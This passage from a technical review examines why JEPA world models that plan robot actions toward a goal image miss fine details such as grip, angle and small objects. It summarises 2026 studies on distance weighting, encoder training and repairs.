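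Moving the object would still reduce the distance by the remaining 4 units, but larger errors elsewhere can outweigh that reduction. A plan that puts the object in the right place but leaves five of the arm's patches slightly wrong could score 5, and the planner would reject it for the plan that scores 4 with the object in the wrong place. A planner that looks one step ahead would also have difficulty going back for the object, because the arm would have to leave its goal pose, which could raise the distance from 4 to as much as 44 before it fell again.

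The object's share also depends on how much its patches change. If each object patch changed three times as much as each arm patch, the object would account for 23% of V-JEPA 2-AC's absolute distance and 47% of DINO-WM's squared distance.

Comparing images patch by patch can also hide progress, as *Slot-JEPA* points out. If an object that covers two patches is out of place, the current image differs from the goal image in four patches, the two the object occupies and the two where it belongs. Four patches differ whether the object is 10 or 40 cm from its destination, so pushing it closer may not reduce the distance between the images' embeddings until it arrives. This effect is weaker in real embeddings because the encoder mixes information between patches, and so an object affects more patches than it covers.

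In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) measured how well the latent distance between two images reflects the difference in task state, meaning the quantities a task depends on, such as the position and angle of a block. They tested LeWorldModel, the small model that trains its own encoder, and DINO-WM, whose encoder is frozen, on pairs of images from five simulated tasks.

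Their explanation starts by splitting the squared distance into separate directions of the embedding:

$$\|z - z_g\|_2^2 = \sum_j (c_j - c_{g,j})^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(c_j - c'_j)^2\big] = 2\lambda_j$$

$c_j$ is the value of the embedding $z$ along direction $j$, and $c_{g,j}$ is the same value for the goal image. $\lambda_j$ is the variance along that direction. The second formula gives direction $j$'s average contribution to the distance between two randomly chosen images, with values $c_j$ and $c'_j$. A direction along which images vary little adds little to this distance. A trained decoder can still recover the block's angle from such a direction by multiplying its small values by a large number, but the planner's distance doesn't rescale them.

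Hu and colleagues also prove that a decoder can recover the state perfectly while latent distance is almost unrelated to it. In their construction, an embedding has $d_z$ independent numbers, of which $d_q$ contain the state. The state numbers have a spread of $\alpha$, compared with 1 for the others. The correlation between latent distance and state distance is then

$$\rho = \left(1 + \frac{d_z - d_q}{\alpha^4 d_q}\right)^{-1/2}$$

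If 6 of 192 numbers contain the state and all 192 have the same spread, the correlation is only 0.18. Halving the spread of those 6 lowers it to 0.04.

The researchers then tried to fix this with SCALE, an extra training term for LeWorldModel. At each training step, SCALE samples 4,096 pairs of images and rewards the encoder if pairs with larger state differences also have larger latent distances. A control version instead trained a small network to read the state from the embedding, which makes the state easy to recover but doesn't require latent distances to reflect it.

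Each cell in the table gives the rank correlation between latent and state distances, followed by the planning success rate. A correlation of 1 would mean that pairs further apart in state are always further apart in latent space. The search uses iCEM, a variant of the cross-entropy method, and the success rates are averages over budgets from 30 to 9,000 candidate plans.

| Task | LeWorldModel | With SCALE | With state readout | DINO-WM |
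|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13, 63.9% | 0.77, 68.3% | 0.18, 69.1% | 0.70, 51.7% |
| Reacher | 0.18, 78.8% | 0.53, 81.4% | 0.17, 80.0% | 0.46, 73.3% |
| Cube | 0.00, 64.3% | 0.56, 70.8% | 0.03, 68.4% | 0.46, 62.5% |
| Two-Room | 0.41, 82.5% | 0.77, 92.7% | 0.41, 83.3% | 0.85, 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.52, 80.9% | 0.80, 83.4% | 0.52, 78.7% | 0.50, 90.4% |

SCALE raised success on every task. It also did so with ordinary CEM, though by only 0.3 percentage points on Reacher. The state readout left the correlations almost unchanged and helped less than SCALE on four of the five tasks. These results are fairly good evidence that planning suffers when the distance gives too little weight to a detail that the embedding contains.

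But planning depends on more than how much weight the distance gives each detail. On Push-T, the version with the state readout did at least as well as SCALE despite a much lower correlation, while DINO-WM had a correlation of 0.70 and the lowest success rate. DINO-WM's prediction error, relative to the typical distance between its own embeddings, was about eight times LeWorldModel's. This may explain its poor result, since weighting the block properly doesn't help much if the predictor puts the block in the wrong place.

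Hu and colleagues bound how far the chosen plan can fall short of the best candidate, with one term for a badly matched distance and one for prediction error. The bound is too loose to forecast success. With 300 candidates, a correlation of 0.7 and perfect predictions, it allows the chosen plan to be 19 standard deviations worse than the best one.

SCALE trains its own encoder and uses a frozen one only for comparison. On four of the five tasks, the frozen encoder's distances tracked the state much better than LeWorldModel's did, so LeWorldModel's correlation of 0.00 on the cube task does not carry over to DINO-WM. The frozen encoder's correlation on that task was 0.46, which is still low enough that the cube may count too little in the distance. Nobody has published this measurement for V-JEPA 2-AC, whose correlation could well be lower in a real room, where many visible things are irrelevant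 to the task.

### Details the encoder doesn't record

Hu and colleagues also tested how well simple models could recover individual details from the embeddings. The table gives $R^2$ for linear models, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Positions have one value per axis, and angles have one each for the cosine and the sine.

| Detail | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel | With SCALE |
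|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: block position | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.98, 0.97 |
| Push-T: block angle | 0.84, 0.59 | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Cube: gripper position | 0.98, 1.00, 0.98 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 |
| Cube: gripper rotation | 0.76, 0.42 | 0.76, −0.26 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| Cube: gripper opening | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Cube: cube position | 0.93, 0.98, 0.89 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 |

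The frozen DINOv2 encoder in DINO-WM represents the positions of the gripper and the cube well, but it represents the gripper's rotation and opening much less well. A robot needs both of these details to fit its fingers around a box. This pattern resembles V-JEPA 2-AC's failures, although V-JEPA 2-AC uses a different encoder and worked with real camera images.

A low value in the table doesn't prove that the embedding lacks the detail. DINO-WM's embedding has 75,264 numbers, but the linear models received a summary of only 1,499, which could have left out small variations. Maes and colleagues found a correlation of 0.979 for the same block's angle, or about 0.96 when squared, which is far above the values in the table. The frozen embedding probably contains more about angles than the table suggests, but in directions that vary little and so would contribute little to the distance between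 embeddings.

Image resolution could contribute to the missed rims, because a coarse patch grid makes small offsets harder to represent. If a patch covers about 6 cm of table, a gripper that stops 4 cm short is off by less than a patch. But an encoder can record where something lies within a patch, so the grid does not by itself set a limit of 4 cm.

An encoder that learns together with the predictor can lose far more than fine detail. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIM, a simulated task where a small disc must push one of several small objects into a coloured zone. LeWorldModel succeeded in 98% of trials on Push-T but in only 3 of 1,200 on SLIM.

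The encoder had dropped both the disc and the objects. A network trained to locate the disc from the embedding was off by 163 pixels on average, about the same as always guessing the middle of the range of positions. The latent distance varied by only 0.1% across 1,000 random plans, so it gave the planner almost no basis for choosing among them.

The researchers attribute this to how little of the image changes in response to actions. Random actions changed 0.37% of the image per prediction on SLIM, compared with 0.64% on Push-T. Over 25 simulator steps, the T-shaped block in Push-T moved 27 pixels, while a SLIM object moved about one because the disc seldom hit anything. An encoder that ignores such objects loses little prediction accuracy. LeWorldModel's added loss term keeps the embeddings spread out but doesn't determine which parts of the scene they describe.

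To check this explanation, Strohm and colleagues changed the simulated physics. With objects twice as large, the original model failed in all 400 trials, since the objects still rarely moved. Lighter objects and a larger, faster disc made more of the picture change, and the model's success rate rose to 10% in one version and 53% in another. An object's size in the goal image therefore mattered less than how often it moved in the training data.

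An extra training task restored most of what the encoder had lost. In this task, called inverse dynamics, a small network had to infer the robot's action from two successive embeddings, which it can do only if the embeddings show what the action changed. Success rose to 35%, and the network that located the disc was now off by 8.5 pixels. Planning required embeddings that recorded the objects, but this was far from sufficient. Pushing still succeeded only 24% of the time when the disc, object and zone were in line, and 16% when the disc had to steer the object. A program with access to the exact positions solved both kinds of pushing task every time.

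A frozen encoder can't unlearn objects in this way, because the robot's recordings never change it. But in a control test with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, success was only 4.8%, or 16.3% with inverse dynamics as an extra training task. That task could adjust only a small layer that reduced 384 numbers to 192. DINO-WM might do better because it keeps a full grid of patches. Still, the result shows that general pretraining doesn't guarantee a useful embedding when the important objects are small.

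In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) added physical measurements to inverse dynamics. They trained an encoder from scratch while a second small network predicted measured positions, angles and speeds from two successive embeddings. The planner used only images. Liu and colleagues tested three training runs on 50 problems per task and took the figures for DINO-WM and LeWorldModel from the LeWorldModel paper.

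| Model | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% |
| LeWorldModel | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% |
| Inverse dynamics only | 94% | 63% | 83% | 85% |
| Inverse dynamics and physical measurements | 100% | 85% | 98% | 87% |

The measurements raised success by 22 percentage points on Reacher and 15 on Push-T, so training with inverse dynamics alone had probably left out useful information about the scene. On the cube task, the gain was only 2 points, and the result was nearly the same as DINO-WM's. Details weren't scored separately, so the experiment can't show whether the model became better at angles, grips or something else.

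Liu and colleagues also compared how the embeddings move during the cube task. LeWorldModel's paths were straighter, which other researchers have treated as helpful for planning. But 95% of their movement was in an average of 17 directions, while the model with physical measurements used about 33 directions and planned better. A straight path can therefore mean that the embedding follows only a few aspects of the scene.

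### Details a still image doesn't show

Some goals are not visible in a photograph, such as the force of a grip, the speed of a ball or a key inside a closed box. A better encoder would not help in these cases, because the image does not contain the information.

A weak grip could contribute to some of V-JEPA 2-AC's failures to hold an object, but no experiment has isolated this cause. The arm's readings include how far the gripper is open but not how hard it presses, so the arm could match the goal image perfectly and still lose its grip as soon as it moves.

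When a detail is hidden, an operator can sometimes choose a goal image that shows its effect. An image of a cup held in the air between two fingers shows that the fingers are supporting it, which an image of the cup standing on the table between the same fingers does not. RoboJEPA's lifting task relied on this kind of evidence. For a container's contents, the operator could use a goal image taken before the lid went on, followed by one of the closed container.

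Estimating speed requires more than one frame, so Liu and colleagues gave their measurement network two successive embeddings. A planner could likewise compare a short predicted clip with a short goal clip to distinguish a ball at rest from one passing through the same place. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor works with single-frame embeddings and would need new training for this.

### Details the search can't produce

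A planner with a correct goal and a sensible distance measure still fails if its search never tries the right movement. A box at an angle would be the clearest example, since the search in V-JEPA 2-AC may leave the gripper's orientation fixed.

A goal image of the finished grasp can also lead the planner to close the gripper too early. If the box is 6 cm wide, the image shows the fingers 6 cm apart, but they first have to open to perhaps 7 or 8 cm to slide over it. A planner that looks one step ahead may set them to 6 cm before they reach the box, and they then land on top of it. The same problem can occur at the cup's rim, because the goal image shows the fingers almost closed, but they have to be open on the way there.

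This explanation is inferred from how the planner scores actions, and the published trials don't test it. It would account for the robot's difficulty with the box even if the encoder recorded the finger opening perfectly. A simple test would be to add a goal image showing the fingers open above the box. If success then rose sharply, the missing intermediate step was a large part of the problem.

Testing too few candidate plans can also cause failures. In Hu and colleagues' Push-T tests, DINO-WM succeeded in 23% of trials with 30 candidates per search and 70% with 9,000. V-JEPA 2-AC tries 8,000 candidates for a single action, so having too few is less likely to explain its missed grasps. Averaging the best candidates could still cause a miss, since averaging a grip on the left side of a rim with one on the right gives a grip in the middle, where there is nothing to hold.

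### Matches nobody asked for

The distance can also penalise differences that don't matter to the operator. Someone who wants a cup on a shelf usually doesn't care where the arm ends up or how bright the room is, but the goal image specifies both.

In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) tested how well DINO-WM works when only the appearance of a scene changes. They altered the background of a maze and of Push-T, or added moving coloured dots that did not affect the task, and compared DINO-WM with a version that learned to ignore such changes.

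This version keeps DINOv2 frozen and adds a small network that reduces each patch from 384 numbers to 32. The network learns from a principle called bisimulation, which treats two situations as equivalent if they develop in the same way. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bisim}} = \Big( \|w - w'\|_2 - \gamma\, \|T(w, a) - T(w', a')\|_2 \Big)^2$$

Here $w$ and $w'$ are the reduced embeddings of two images, $a$ and $a'$ are the recorded actions, and $T$ predicts the next reduced embedding. The loss is small if the distance between $w$ and $w'$ matches the distance between their predicted successors, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Embeddings of the same maze with a checked and a plain background should then end up close together, because the ball moves identically in both.

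Giving every image the same embedding would also satisfy this loss, so the researchers added a term that keeps the embeddings spread out. They did not apply this term to the direction in which DINOv2's embeddings of the maze varied most, because that direction mainly reflected the background.

The table shows success rates over 50 trials, calculated from the relative losses that Toso and colleagues report. Both Push-T models were trained on only 1,000 samples. For the maze, the researchers also trained an ordinary DINO-WM on recordings, 40% of which had altered backgrounds.

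| Change at test time | Maze: DINO-WM | Maze: DINO-WM, varied training | Maze: bisimulation | Push-T: DINO-WM | Push-T: bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 82% | 78% | 48% | 36% |
| Slight colour change | 72% | 82% | 80% | 38% | 36% |
| Colour gradient | 60% | 82% | 76% | 38% | 36% |
| Large colour change | 56% | 68% | 86% | 14% | 32% |
| Large colour gradient | 48% | 64% | 78% | 24% | 32% |
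| Moving dots | 78% | 82% | 82% | 12% | 30% |

Bisimulation made planning much less sensitive to appearance, but success on Push-T in the familiar setting was 12 percentage points lower. With 50 trials per model, this gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, bisimulation raises overall success on Push-T only when more than about 60% of runs take place under changed conditions like those tested.

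The version of DINO-WM with varied training data used the same frozen encoder and distance as the original, and differed only in that its predictor had learned from altered backgrounds. Its average relative loss in the maze was 7.8%, compared with 21.5% for the original. Much of DINO-WM's sensitivity therefore seems to come from a predictor that can't handle unfamiliar embeddings, and less from the distance. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor learned from many real scenes, which should give it some of the same protection.

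Bisimulation also has a drawback that the success rates don't measure. It discards details that don't affect how the scene develops, which usually include the colour of a block. A robot that had learned this invariance perfectly might treat red and blue blocks of the same shape as interchangeable, and put the blue one on the left when the goal image shows the red one there. The extra network also learns from recordings of one environment, so the planner loses some of the generality that a frozen encoder provides.

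### Low distance and finished tasks

Extending the patch example shows why distance to the goal image is an unreliable measure of success. The arm again accounts for 40 units of distance and the cup for 4. In the last row, dimmer light changes each of the 256 patches by 0.1 units.

| Final scene (illustrative) | Distance to goal image | Is the cup where it belongs? |
|---|---|---|
| Arm and cup match the image | 0 | Yes |
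| Arm matches, cup hasn't moved | 4 | No |
| Cup matches, arm is elsewhere | 40 | Yes |
| Arm and cup match, light is dimmer | 25.6 | Yes |

No distance threshold separates success from failure in this table. A limit of 10, for example, would accept the untouched cup and reject two finished tasks. Planning can be less affected than judging success because the search only ranks candidates. In dimmer light, the robot may still choose the right movement even though the distance never gets close to zero.

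A goal image therefore doesn't fully specify the goal. The encoder determines which differences from the goal image the planner can detect, and the distance function determines how much weight each one gets. Replacing DINOv2 with V-JEPA 2, or absolute differences with squared ones, can change which states count as reaching the goal, even if the goal image stays the same.

An operator can allow for this to some extent by placing the camera close, so that the object covers more patches, and by photographing the goal with the arm in a convenient final pose. Taking the photograph just before the run also keeps the background and light similar. It would also help to photograph a few near misses, such as the cup turned by 30 degrees or the fingers 2 cm too far apart, and compute their latent distance to the goal image. If a near miss is almost as close to the goal image as a second photograph of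 the correct scene, the planner probably can't be relied on for that detail. This test needs no search or trained predictor.

### How much the repairs can do

Goal-image planners could supplement the latent distance or reshape it through training. A separate program could check whether the task is finished, and the planner could compare the arm's position readings with the desired ones. Each of these changes would help with some failures.

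A success check would stop the robot from treating the untouched cup as a finished task. It could also detect a lost object. In *AgentRoboCritic*, 9.5% of the grasp failures were attempts to lift or carry something with an already empty gripper. But a check at the end wouldn't help the planner choose which way to move.

Requiring the planner to complete each subgoal before starting the next can lower its success rate. Strohm and colleagues split each push into stages, such as placing the disc behind the object and pushing the object halfway, and used a small network to turn a sentence for each stage into a goal embedding. With a fixed schedule, 34% of trials succeeded. When the next stage began only after the simulator showed that the previous one was complete, success fell to 21.5%, because most pushes never met the condition for the halfway stage. A rule that moved on when the latent distance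 had dropped far enough or had stopped improving did about as well as the schedule.

Position readings describe the arm more precisely than an embedding does. Terver and colleagues' optional cost term could specify the gripper's position, along with its rotation and opening if the readings include them. But the term doesn't cover the object, and it increases the arm's influence on the total cost. A sensible design might use the readings for the arm and leave the arm's patches out of the image distance. In the patch example, the object would then make up the whole visual distance instead of 9%. The operator would still have to supply readings that suit the approach, because the finger opening of a finished grasp is too narrow for reaching around the box.

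Reshaping the distance is the most direct way to handle details that it weights too lightly. SCALE improved success by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points in the iCEM tests, but 29% of cube trials still failed. *D-JEPA* (2026) gives examples in which a decision-aligned world model completes a grasp that the unaligned version misses from the same starting state. These examples don't show how often alignment fixes a failed grasp.

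*Slot-JEPA* changes how the planner measures distance to the goal image, using a V-JEPA 2.1 encoder that stays frozen while the predictor learns a task. It divides the embedding into groups called slots, each with a mask that marks where its content appears in the picture. The planner then calculates how far each predicted mask would have to move to match the corresponding mask in the goal image. The measured distance is therefore larger for an object 40 cm from its destination than for one 10 cm away, even if neither overlaps the goal position. This improved planning in six flat simulated environments and four robot-arm tasks.

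The method is well suited to misplaced objects, but probably less so to small errors in a grip. A slot can contain several objects, part of one, or some background, so the cup may not get its own mask. A mask also mainly describes where something is, so turning a round cup to face its handle the other way would change its mask very little.

Most of these repairs work by adding information about what matters. SCALE and the physically grounded model needed exact measurements of the scene during training, which are easy to get in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. Bisimulation learns from how scenes develop, which doesn't show whether colour matters to an operator. Staged goals add the missing information as images. On SLIM, Strohm and colleagues gave the planner images of the disc behind the object, the object halfway through the push, and the finished push. Success rose from 27% to 62%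 on straight pushes and from 16% to 55% on pushes that needed steering, without changes to the encoder or the distance measure. A person or another system still has to produce these images for each new task.
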